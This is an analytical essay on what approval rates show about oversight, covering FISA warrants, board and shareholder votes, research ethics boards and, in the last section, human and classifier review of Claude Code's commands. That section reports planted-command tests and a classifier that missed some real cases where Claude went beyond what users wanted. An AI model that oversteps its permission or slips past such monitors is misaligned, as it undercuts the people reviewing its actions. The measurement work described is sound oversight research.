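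The auditors also found that 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court authorised between January 2015 and March 2020, or at most 2.6%, had a Woods File that was missing in whole or in part. Four of those were among the 29 applications in the sample, a rate of 14%. If the auditors had drawn 29 applications at random from a population with a rate of 2.6%, the chance of finding four or more would be less than 1%. Either the wider count missed some incomplete files, or the sample came from offices with unusually poor records, in which case it would be a mistake to apply the sample's error rate to all 7,000 applications.

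### How reassuring is a count of four material errors?

Only four of the 209 errors, about 2%, were material. They affected at most four of the 29 applications, which suggests that most FISA applications contained careless errors of detail but no important ones. Even a material error doesn't always make an approval wrongful, since the remaining facts may still establish probable cause.

One reason for caution is that the Justice Department, which files the applications, decided which errors were material. It had an interest in finding few material errors, although it was reporting to a court that could question its assessment.

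The other is that checking an application sentence by sentence works well for finding unsupported statements but poorly for finding omissions. To discover that the FBI had left out Page's work with another agency, an investigator had to look through records that the application did not mention. The 2019 review went much further into a single investigation than the audit could go into 29, so it may have found more serious problems because of the depth of its search as well as the peculiarities of the case.

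Clarke's argument about filtering explains why an agency drops requests that would look weak to a judge, but not why it would check the accuracy of requests that look strong. The Woods Procedures were supposed to ensure such checks, but agents and supervisors neglected the procedures while the court's approval rate stayed high. The government could therefore be very good at predicting what the court would approve but much less careful about whether each statement in a request was true.

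### When the judge fails and when the filter fails

Both kinds of failure occurred in the case of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead in her home in Louisville, Kentucky, in March 2020. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, later investigations found that officers had lied under oath to obtain the search warrant. The judge could not have discovered this by spending more time on the affidavit. The affidavit also contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, which police needed to show to justify a no-knock entry. The judge could have noticed that gap by reading the affidavit carefully, but reportedly signed five such warrants within 12 minutes.

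Most of the errors in the Woods audit were more like the officers' lies than the missing evidence, in that the judge could not see them. Attentive and careless judges alike would probably have approved a coherent application with a false detail. The court's counts of modified requests also miss such errors, since a judge has no reason to change an application that appears sound. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the FBI's filter was faulty, but it doesn't show much about how carefully the judges read.

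In its audit, DOJ OIG concluded that the breaches raised serious questions about the supervisors' checks, and that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had made full use of its own periodic accuracy reviews. Some FBI field staff played down the breaches even during the audit.

But the court bears some of the blame, because it relied on the FBI's checks when it could have asked to see some of the files. The auditors found breaches in all 29 of their cases, so the judges would probably have discovered the problem with a handful of spot checks. These would not have exposed every omission, but they would have shown the judges how far to trust the applications. They would also have given supervisors a reason to expect that someone might check the files.

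The FBI and the Justice Department accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations and had carried out five by the time the full report appeared. The disclosure and certification rules of April 2024 address omissions more directly than the Woods Procedures. But the judge still can't tell from a signed certificate how carefully the official checked the file. Finding out would require another audit or planted tests of the officials who sign.

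## Votes inside company boards

Outsiders know even less about company boards than about the FISA court. Boards keep their minutes private, and US companies don't disclose how each director voted. Researchers have mostly had to infer what boards do from rare public events, such as the firing of a CEO, or from interviews in which directors may exaggerate their influence.

A complete record of votes would still miss much of the disagreement. A CEO who senses opposition can change or drop a proposal, and directors who lose an argument often vote with the majority. Two studies partly avoid this problem. One uses the board minutes of Israeli companies, and the other uses directors' votes made public under a Chinese rule.

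### Eleven companies' minutes

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained the minutes of eleven Israeli companies, each for one year between 2007 and 2009. The government owned nine of the companies outright and about half of the other two. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and recorded what each person said.

Schwartz-Ziv divided the 4,758 pages into 2,459 issues. The board made a decision on 1,422 of these and only heard an update on the other 1,037. For each decision, she noted whether the board voted with management's proposal, partly with it or against it, and whether the vote was unanimous. She also noted when a board asked for more information or took an initiative. She classed an initiative as minor if the board slightly modified the proposal, and major if the board helped decide what the company should do. She reviewed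 her coding at least twice, but no second person coded the minutes independently, so we don't know how often another reader would have disagreed.

The table gives the average across the eleven companies.

| What the board did | Share of | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Voted against management's proposal | Decisions | 0.9% |
| Voted only partly in line with it | Decisions | 1.5% |
| Split, with at least one director opposing or abstaining | Decisions | 3.3% |
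| Had more than one option to choose from | Decisions | 1.0% |
| Asked for more information or an update | All issues | 8.0% |
| Took a minor initiative | All issues | 4.7% |
| Took a major initiative | All issues | 3.4% |

The approval rate is about 99% if partial agreement counts as approval, and 97.5% if it doesn't. The working paper's abstract gives the rate of disagreement with the CEO as 3.3%, but that is the rate of split votes. The published version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), *What do boards really do?*, corrects the disagreement rate to 2.5%.

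Some of the decisions were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the last meeting, but leaving those out raises the rate of disagreement only to about 3%. Among the remaining decisions, boards disagreed with management least often on business matters (1%), compared with 4.5% on finance and 4.5% on personnel. But many business choices never came to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the CEO chose a new one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

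A board can vote with management and still change the proposal. If a board approved a lease but revised some of its details, for example, Schwartz-Ziv counted a minor initiative, which at the FISA court would be a modified approval. Across all the companies, boards took 228 initiatives but voted wholly or partly against management only about 35 times, so more than 190 initiatives came with no recorded disagreement.

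Boards disagreed, asked for information or took an initiative on 19% of issues, and did so at least once in 63% of meetings. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards are "active monitors," which mostly supervise management but sometimes help run the company. About two-thirds of the issues were supervisory, such as audits and financial reports, and boards were most active on these. They asked for more information on 26% of audit matters, compared with 11% of issues overall.

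A request for information shows that a director was paying attention, but not that the answer could have changed the vote. Two large companies in the sample asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. At the first, a director asked about the cost, the CEO gave a total without explaining the assumptions, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. At the second, the CEO provided detailed costs, but the directors also asked which employees would qualify and which jobs the company would refill. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, after receiving and discussing the answers. Both boards approved management's plan, but the second looks much more likely to have refused if the answers had been poor.

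Eleven companies from one country are a small sample, and their directors had unusually little money at stake, earning between $185 and $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. The minutes also leave out conversations between the CEO and directors between meetings, when a CEO might learn that a proposal would fail.

### Public dissent in China

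Since 2004, China's securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote. These directors have no significant business ties to the company and make up at least a third of the board. In a survey of 204 companies, chairmen put 88% of proposals on the agenda and other insiders added the rest.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, searched annual reports from 2004 to 2012 for every proposal that at least one independent director opposed or abstained on. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings. Using the survey's figures for how often boards meet, they estimated that dissent occurred at about 0.6% of meetings.

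Boards in the survey averaged 3.6 proposals per meeting, so independent directors dissented on roughly 0.2% of proposals. In Israel, 2.5% of all decisions were split, about ten times the rate. The Chinese count leaves out dissent by other directors, and the disclosure rule gives managers a strong reason to settle disagreements before the vote.

Chinese boards passed 92% of proposals even when an independent director dissented. If they passed every other proposal, they approved about 99.98% of those they voted on, a slightly higher rate than the FISA court's.

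To find out who dissents, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who split over the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain the results. In these votes, a director's average chance of dissenting was 34%. Directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second. Chinese rules allow only two terms, so a second-term director has no reappointment to lose. Directors who were younger or better known in the press dissented more. Lawyers were the most likely of any profession to dissent, and the heads of other companies were the least likely. Directors who shared a home town, university, employer or military unit with the company's leaders also tended to vote with them.

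Nearly half of the contested proposals concerned investments, mergers and restructuring, or deals with related parties, where insiders can most easily enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. Dissent was more common at companies that performed poorly or were owed a lot of money by related parties. It was less common where the largest shareholder owned a big stake, perhaps because such shareholders choose more compliant directors.

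Dissent was risky for directors. About 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of their colleagues. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of their colleagues. Dissenters who sat on several boards did not leave their other boards faster than their colleagues did, so they don't seem to have been giving up board work altogether.

Dissent also brought rewards. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than their colleagues did. When the regulator punished a company, about 44% of its independent directors received a penalty, but a director who had dissented had about a 31% chance of receiving one.

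The companies suffered more visibly. Their share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market around the announcement, and banks lent them less over the following year than they lent to similar companies. The regulator almost always opened an investigation. Jiang and colleagues describe dissent as "passive monitoring" because it informs outsiders about a company but does not usually block the proposal. They accept that dissent may not have caused all of these consequences, since directors may dissent because they expect the regulator to step in.

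Researchers disagree about how much directors benefit from dissent. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that vigilant directors in China lost more seats and got no long-run reward, possibly because companies prefer lax directors. Penalties may matter more. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, directors became more likely to vote against management after the regulator punished someone in their network of fellow board members for negligence, and the effect was long-lasting. The proposals presumably didn't get worse after these punishments, so a board's approval rate depends partly on the consequences its directors fear.

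### Can a unanimous board still constrain management?

*Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) offers a theory of why boards rarely split. As Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach summarise the model, directors who signal that the CEO or a project is poor may lose their seats, so they avoid open dissent and the board usually votes unanimously for management. Malenko, who modelled how directors communicate before a vote, mentions a real case of this kind, in which a company left an outside director off its list of candidates after he openly criticised the manager's press releases at a board meeting.

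A simplified version of the argument shows when such a director would still vote no. Let g be what the director gains if the board blocks a bad proposal, c what the director loses if the attempt fails, and p the chance that enough colleagues will join in. Voting no is worthwhile only if

p > c / (g + c).

If a failed attempt to block a proposal would hurt a director four times as much as a successful one would help, the director has to be more than 80% sure of winning for the attempt to be worthwhile. Private doubts don't make a director that confident, but evidence that every director can see might. So the directors would go along with management until the evidence was overwhelming, then turn against management together.

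A CEO who understands this will avoid proposals bad enough to unite the board against them. The board could then approve everything unanimously and still limit what the CEO proposes, much as a court can when applicants filter their requests. But the limit would be loose, because doubtful proposals would pass along with good ones. The more directors stand to lose from a failed attempt to oppose the CEO, the looser the limit becomes.

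The Israeli minutes support parts of this account. Disagreement was common during discussion, and directors in the minority often voted with the majority in the end. At two companies, the directors thought the CEO's budget needed substantial cuts. One board made the CEO prepare a new budget. At the other, the CEO told the directors that he saw their intervention as verging on a vote of no confidence in him, and they approved the budget he wanted. He had made it harder for them to oppose him, but the vote was recorded in the data as an ordinary approval.

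Boards could also act against a CEO without a vote. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their CEO during the year. At least two of these departures looked voluntary but weren't. In one case, the company's operating results became so bad that the CEO stopped reporting them to the board. Some directors told him privately that he was wrong for the role, and he found another job, after which the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

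But fear of removal is a weak explanation for the Israeli votes. Government ministers appoint these directors, and reappointment doesn't depend on how they or the company perform. They had less to fear from the CEO than most directors do, but still backed management 97.5% of the time. They may have trusted the CEO, lacked the information to object or wanted to avoid an awkward meeting. Unanimous votes alone aren't enough to tell these reasons apart from the one in Warther's model.

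The Chinese data provide a better test because directors on the same board had different amounts to lose by dissenting. As the model predicts, directors who still needed reappointment dissented less, and dissenters were more likely to lose their seats.

There is also some evidence that managers adjust what they propose. Second-term directors dissented more than first-term colleagues voting on the same proposal, but this difference disappeared when Jiang and colleagues compared directors across companies. They think managers are less likely to put forward a bad proposal when directors are ready to object. If so, bolder directors can stop bad proposals without casting more dissenting votes. The evidence is indirect, since companies with more second-term directors may differ in other ways.

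However, many Chinese directors dissented even when they could not win. About 70% of the contested proposals had only one dissenter, and nearly all of the proposals passed. The simplified argument can't explain this, because it assumes that a failed objection only hurts the director. When companies publish the votes, a director who loses can still gain some protection from penalties and a reputation for independence. Board votes in most countries are private, so directors there have less reason to object when they expect to lose.

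### Votes by shareholders

Shareholders vote on directors and, at US companies, hold an advisory vote on executives' pay, known as say on pay. These votes are public and very favourable. In the 2026 season, directors received an average of 95% of the vote across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies, according to the *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Average support for executive pay was about 92% by mid-May, compared with about 91% in 2025, according to *Proxy Season Early Review* (Morrison, 2026).

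These averages are shares of votes, while an approval rate is a share of proposals. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) gives both for executive pay. Halfway through the season, average support was 92.3%, and only six of 1,108 pay proposals had failed, an approval rate of 99.5%. Another 38 or so passed with less than 70% of the vote. The share of votes is more informative because it shows how much opposition there was even when a proposal passed.

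Opposition is especially easy to overlook in director elections. The company's candidates usually run unopposed, and many companies use plurality voting, which lets shareholders vote for a candidate or abstain but not vote against one. An unopposed candidate wins no matter how many shareholders abstain.

Such protests still seem to matter. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala, 2016) found that directors who faced more of them were more likely to leave the board or move to a less prominent position on it. *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examined uncontested elections from 2007 to 2020 and found that a dissenting vote from an actively managed fund was associated with the director being 2.6 percentage points less likely to be on the board three years later. For a passive fund, the difference was 1.1 points. Both studies report associations, and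 unpopular directors may have been more likely to leave anyway.

High support is harder to interpret if a company negotiates with its investors before the vote. Suppose a company plans a pay package that would get 60% of the vote. It consults its largest shareholders, drops a bonus they dislike and wins 92%. Another company gets 92% from investors who barely looked at the package. The published results are identical, but only the first company's shareholders changed anything. Telling the two apart would require comparing the first draft of each package with the final version, as it would for applications to the FISA court.

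Companies have good reason to deal with objections early. The *2026 Proxy Season Review*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, warns that investors' expectations are rising and that a low vote on pay increasingly gives activist investors an opening to attack the company. Even so, support for executive pay in 2026 reached its highest level in three seasons, although median CEO pay in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose to a record of about $17.5 million. Shareholders may simply have been content, and *U.S. Proxy Season* (2026), on the same forum, suggests that good market returns in 2025 may have contributed to the high support.

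Companies can also design pay packages to satisfy proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how investors should vote. Votes on pay in 2026 differed sharply depending on what ISS, one of the two leading advisers, had recommended, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). ISS had also begun testing whether pay matches performance over five years instead of three. Support rose, although it should have fallen if a stricter test had caught companies by surprise. Either companies adjusted in time or the new test made little difference to most of them.

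Some companies may soon find it harder to predict what investors will support. *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that several prominent investors now disregard proxy advisers and run their own reviews. If high support depends on companies knowing in advance what will pass, unexpectedly low votes should become more common, at least until companies learn what each investor wants.

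## Tests of research ethics boards

No reliable national approval rate exists for the institutional review boards (IRBs) that oversee research on people in the United States. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a review of earlier studies, found that no national mechanism existed for gathering systematic evidence about IRB review. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted about 2,300 boards and recommended that federal officials improve even the data on how many studies the boards review.

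The best-known count covers a single board, Coast IRB, and became public at a congressional hearing in 2009, after GAO investigators had persuaded Coast to approve a fictitious study. In a planted test like this one, the investigators know beforehand that the request should be refused.

### Coast's approval record

Coast was a for-profit company in Colorado Springs. At the hearing, Congressman Edward Markey said that, according to the company's own records, it had reviewed 356 proposals in five years and approved all of them. Seven members voted on each proposal, and one of the 2,492 votes was a dissent, according to the hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012). Press coverage reported one rejection in 356 proposals, but Markey described a single dissenting vote on a proposal that passed.

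Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, said the company had approved more studies than that total and suggested that Markey was looking at figures from its internal audits. He also believed that Coast had refused some studies, but he didn't know how many. Members asked him for a full count, but the transcript gives no corrected figure.

Dueber was probably right that the list was incomplete. Coast claimed in a press release to have overseen thousands of trials, and some 300 studies were affected when the company stopped taking new work in April 2009, according to The Washington Times (2009). So the 100% approval rate applies only to the records Markey had. If those records listed only approved studies, the rate can't show whether Coast refused any others.

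Even a complete record of 356 approvals would be weak evidence that Coast was lax. If an event never occurs in n independent attempts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or 0.8% for 356 attempts. Assuming a board never refuses a good study, its refusal rate is the share of studies that are bad multiplied by the fraction of those it catches. A board that stopped two-thirds of bad studies could therefore approve all 356 if no more than about 1.3% were bad.

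### A fictitious study sent to three boards

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators without medical expertise invented a device company, a researcher and a surgical gel. They searched online for independent boards, which are not part of the organisation doing the research, and chose three that seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. They sent each board a protocol, the written plan for a study.

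The gel was supposed to help women heal after abdominal surgery. Someone other than the surgeon would pour a litre of it into the patient's abdomen. The product's name implied a strength of 2.5%, but the protocol did not identify the other 97.5% of the gel. It mentioned animal tests but omitted their results, along with who would operate and where. The gel also matched some of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) examples of devices that pose a "significant risk." To complete the application, the investigators forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher.

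Two of the boards, Argus and Fox, rejected the study. The manager at Fox thought it was so poor that she didn't send it to the board members, and she later told investigators it was "awful." Argus's members voted unanimously against it, and one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board."

Coast's members approved it 7–0. The minutes described the gel as "probably very safe." Before the final vote, the board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level but did not ask for the animal results. The board's chair told congressional staff that she had relied on the main medical reviewer's recommendation and had not read the whole protocol. The seven votes in favour were therefore not seven independent checks. This is also a reason for caution in interpreting the 2,491 favourable votes in Markey's figures.

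The approval rate for this study depends heavily on how approvals are counted, because no board approved it as submitted and the investigators withdrew it from Argus and Fox before either reviewed it further.

| Submissions counted | What counts as approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Approval at the first decision, without changes | 0 of 3 |
| All three | Approval in the end | 1 of 3 |
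| Those the applicant did not withdraw | Approval in the end | 1 of 1 |

If Argus and Fox recorded the study as withdrawn, their annual figures would show no refusal, although both had found the defects. Coast's figures would show an approval with changes. Anyone who treated required changes as a sign of careful review would credit Coast for rewording the consent form, although this made the study no less dangerous.

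The three submissions were nearly identical, but the investigators falsely told Coast, and apparently not the other two boards, that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. In its minutes, Coast gave this clearance as a reason not to assess the risk further. One of its doctors asked whether the claim was true, but nobody checked the FDA's public database. The doctor told his colleagues by email that a lack of FDA approval would not change his recommendation, so Coast might well have approved the study even without the false claim.

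Two of the three boards caught the safety problems, but none questioned the forged CV or licence. The licence was dated 1990, although Virginia requires doctors to renew theirs every two years. A single catch rate for all defects would hide this difference.

### Was Coast's approval wrongful?

Dueber told the hearing that two toxicologists had found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the planned dose. He had received their report only the day before. Congressman Greg Walden pointed out that this did not mean the whole gel was safe. GAO had not checked whether the other boards were right about the danger.

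But the rules require a board to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, and Coast couldn't have done that without knowing what was in most of the gel or seeing any animal results. Given the information Coast had, it was wrong to approve the study, even if the gel would have turned out to be harmless.

GAO and the FDA disagreed about whether patients could have been hurt. Kutz testified that a real company could have started testing on people once it had Coast's approval. Joanne Less of the FDA replied that a device with a significant risk also needs the agency's permission. She described the rules correctly, but they rely on the company to report to the FDA, and a company willing to invent a clearance might not do so.

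The FDA had inspected Coast four times before the test. The first three inspections found minor violations. After the fourth, the agency sent Coast a warning letter in March 2008 for misusing expedited review, in which a board lets one person decide on a low-risk study. Coast submitted a plan to correct this and approved the gel about seven months later. Inspectors usually follow two or three studies through a board's files to check that it followed the regulations, whereas Kutz's investigators tested how the members would handle a bad protocol.

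Coast agreed in April 2009 to stop reviewing new studies under FDA rules and to keep new subjects out of existing ones. It later closed. By then it had come to admit, in a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, that "we were mistaken despite the best of intentions."

### When boards disagree about the same study

Researchers can test reviewers without deceiving anyone by sending the same request to several of them. For *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Plous and Herzog collected 150 protocols from the committees that review animal experiments at 50 American colleges and universities, three from each, and had a second committee review each one afresh. The two committees' judgements agreed no better than chance.

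*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* found that boards reviewing research on people sometimes asked for different, even conflicting, changes to identical protocols. A researcher running one study at several hospitals might therefore not be able to satisfy every board with the same protocol.

Comparisons like these measure reliability, or how much the result depends on who does the review, but not strictness. Suppose two boards each refuse 10 of the same 100 protocols. If they refuse the same 10, they agree completely. If their refusals don't overlap, they disagree on 20, although both boards are just as strict. Two boards that approve everything without reading it also agree completely.

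The share of cases on which two boards agree can be misleading for another reason. If each board approves 98% of protocols at random, they will agree on about 96% of them by luck alone (0.98² + 0.02²). Researchers therefore often correct for chance with a measure called kappa:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and e is the share expected by chance. In this example both are 96%, so kappa is 0. When approval is nearly universal, a high agreement rate is no more reassuring than the approval rate itself.

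If each protocol has one right answer, boards that disagree on 20 protocols must make at least 20 mistakes between them, but these could be wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals. The same problem arose in the Letitia James case, where grand juries reached different decisions on the same charges. The GAO test shows more than a repeat review would because the investigators designed the protocol to be defective, so the board that disagreed with the other two was wrong.

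### Applicants who choose their board

Disagreement between boards matters more when an applicant can pick whichever one approves the study, a practice known as IRB shopping. GAO told all three boards by email that the company was shopping for an IRB. Coast replied with a coupon for a free first review, worth $1,300, and invited the company to compare it with another board. Kutz understood the rules at the time to allow a real company to ignore the two refusals and use Coast's approval.

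If each board has a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, and boards decide independently, an applicant who tries three boards has a 70% chance of at least one approval (1 − (2/3)³). With five boards, the chance is 87%. The refusal rate per submission therefore overstates how many studies the system stops, because most of the bad studies go ahead even though each board refuses most of those it sees.

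In a second undercover operation, GAO invented its own board, with a three-legged dog as president. It registered the board with the federal health department, HHS, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a study involving invasive surgery, seeking approval for a new site, and five other companies made inquiries. The committee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said the company's research coordinator had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround.

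One company is weak evidence of how common shopping is, and an applicant can want a fast review without wanting a lax one. The FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier decisions by other boards, but dropped the idea in 2006. At the hearing, Less said that public comments had given the agency no real reason for concern, and that companies often use several boards for legitimate reasons, such as starting work at different sites sooner. Despite his company's coupon, Dueber said that shopping was a problem and favoured a shared database of submissions.

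If applicants do take their weak studies to lenient boards, approval rates will understate the difference between boards, as they may for Utah's judges.

### Few measures of whether boards protect people

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) brought together the research on how American boards work. Grady later said that none of the 45 studies they found had tried to measure how effective the boards were, according to CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*.

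GAO similarly found in 2023 that the FDA and the HHS Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) check whether boards follow the regulations, but neither had assessed how well the boards protect people. GAO accepted that this is hard to assess because no validated measures exist and boards are only one of several safeguards. A study might go well because the researcher was careful, or badly despite a good review.

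The agencies also inspect few boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, and OHRP aimed for only three or four routine ones a year. Even at the FDA's pace, inspecting all 2,300 boards once would take about 17 years. When the FDA reviewed its inspection programme in 2024, it found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

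GAO recommended that HHS convene experts to examine ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate. It suggested surveys, audits by other boards and "mock protocols," which are fake study proposals used to test a board. HHS's advisory committee spent much of a March 2023 meeting on the recommendation, according to PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research oversight. That October, the committee advised using existing standards and inspections, developing new tools and funding research into the best methods. A public panel discussed four possible approaches in October 2024.

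HHS did not adopt a new approach. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented, because officials had consulted widely and weighed the options. This is a reasonable reading of a recommendation to act "as appropriate," but "implemented" here doesn't mean that anyone has measured effectiveness. GAO's other three recommendations, on inspections and data accuracy, were still open or only partly addressed in December 2025, and OHRP said that staff cuts had slowed its work.

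### Objections to planted tests

Dueber complained at the hearing that GAO had tested only three boards and asked why it had not tried 40 or 50. Three boards were too few for a precise estimate. If boards like these have a typical catch rate, a result of two out of three is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The same proportion from 45 boards would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

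The precision matters because a good estimate of the catch rate would make approval statistics much more useful. If a board refuses a share r of its submissions, never refuses a good one and has a catch rate of k, its wrongful approvals make up this share of all submissions:

w = r(1 − k) / k

If a board refuses 1% of submissions and catches two-thirds of those it should refuse, it wrongly approves about 0.5% of all submissions. If it catches only 9%, it wrongly approves about 10% of all submissions, and if it catches 99%, about 0.01%. We can't tell from three tests which of these situations we are in.

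The boards weren't a random sample. GAO had looked for ones with light paperwork, and Kutz said the coupon was another reason for choosing Coast. The test therefore probably made independent boards look worse than they are. It also included no university boards, the most common kind. Adil Shamoo, a professor who works on the protection of research subjects, told The Scientist (*Trial safety lacking, says GAO*) that a million people would be at risk if 10% of boards were bad. The 10% was hypothetical, and the real share can't be estimated from the GAO test.

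Another objection is that the study was unlike anything a board normally sees. Dueber said that Coast had never before received a fraudulent study and that nobody had an economic reason to send one. That is a fair defence of missing the forged licence, but the protocol's worst faults were clear from reading it, and Argus and Fox found them without uncovering the fraud. A more serious concern is that real bad studies have subtler flaws. A board that rejects an absurd protocol might still approve a competent-looking one with a badly chosen dose, so the catch rate for crude defects could greatly overstate how well boards detect bad studies.

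Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009) reported that Dueber also called the test illegal. He said GAO had committed fraud against a company it had no reason to suspect of a crime. By his account, Coast spent more than $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people. He thought GAO should have called a conference of regulators and leading boards instead. A conference would probably not have revealed that a board's chair voted for a protocol she hadn't read.

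Testers could avoid some of the harm by asking boards to agree in advance to receive an occasional mock protocol, without knowing when, and by reporting results without naming the boards. Reviewers who expect a test may read everything more carefully, which would benefit the people in the studies but make the measured catch rate higher than that of boards outside the scheme. Mock protocols would still take reviewers' time, so testers would have to send few enough to avoid delaying real research.

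Many defenders of ethics boards would say that refusals are the wrong measure, because boards protect people mainly by improving studies. The questions from Argus and Fox show how this could work. A real researcher might have sent the animal results, named the surgeons and proposed a safer plan, and the final approval rate would have been 100%. But Coast also asked for changes, and the conflicting demands in the repeat reviews can't all have been improvements.

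Researchers could test this defence by giving a board a protocol with a fixable fault, such as a missing plan for monitoring side effects. If the board asks for the plan and then approves the study, it has done its job without refusing anything. Researchers could also show independent experts the first and final versions of real protocols, without saying which is which, and ask which is safer for participants.

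## Approval rates when people review AI actions and recommendations

In its original default setting, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, asks users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file on their computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Neither post gives the number of requests or the period covered, so it's hard to know whether users became less critical or Anthropic counted differently.

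Both rates cover only prompts that a person answered. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, don't trigger a prompt. Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written one for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off.

Claude Code's settings mostly hold back requests that users would approve anyway, the opposite of the filtering at the FISA court. This should lower the approval rate for the remaining requests, but users still approve 97% of them.

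Claude Code users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes for whole tasks. Many of those rejections probably mean only that the user wanted a different approach, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch mistakes. A plan comes up once per task, whereas prompts to approve commands can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

### What 930 approvals out of 1,000 leave open

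Suppose a developer approves 930 of 1,000 prompts, and 20 of the 1,000 commands are harmful. The 70 refusals could include all 20 harmful commands or none of them.

| Harmful commands refused | Catch rate | Harmful commands approved | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| 1.4 on average (refusing at random) | 7% | 18.6 | 68.6 |
| None | 0% | 20 | 70 |

The approval rate is 93% in every row, but a test with planted commands can show which row applies. If the developer's employer plants 50 commands known to be harmful and the developer stops 45, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If the developer treats real harmful commands like the planted ones, about two of the 20 real ones got through, and probably between one and four.

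The test can't measure how many of the 1,000 commands were harmful. Someone would have to audit a sample of the approved ones to estimate that.

### A planted test with 1,053 people

In a large test of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

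Only 143 testers stopped the command, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is barely above the 3% of prompts that users refuse in ordinary work.

Under the formula for wrongful approvals at ethics boards, w = r(1 − k) / k, a refusal rate (r) of 3% and a catch rate (k) of 13.6% would mean that harmful approvals make up 19% of all prompts. The real share is surely far lower. The formula assumes that reviewers never refuse a good request, but developers refuse many harmless commands because they want something done another way. The 19% is therefore an upper limit, provided that users catch real dangers as often as the testers caught planted ones.

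Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than a person, checks risky actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

The classifier probably has a higher approval rate than people do. In an earlier trial on 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If nearly all ordinary actions are harmless, it approves more than 99% of them, compared with the users' 97%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of actions. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the users did, even though it probably refused less often overall.

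A count of refusals can overstate how well a review works. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work." But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁵). False alarms could therefore account for most of Gusto's figure.

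Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was arguing for auto mode. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own database. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, so testers might have caught even fewer subtle ones.

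Anthropic has less evidence about subtler cases. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes stop a harmful action.

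### Risk scores in Spain and unemployment profiles in Poland

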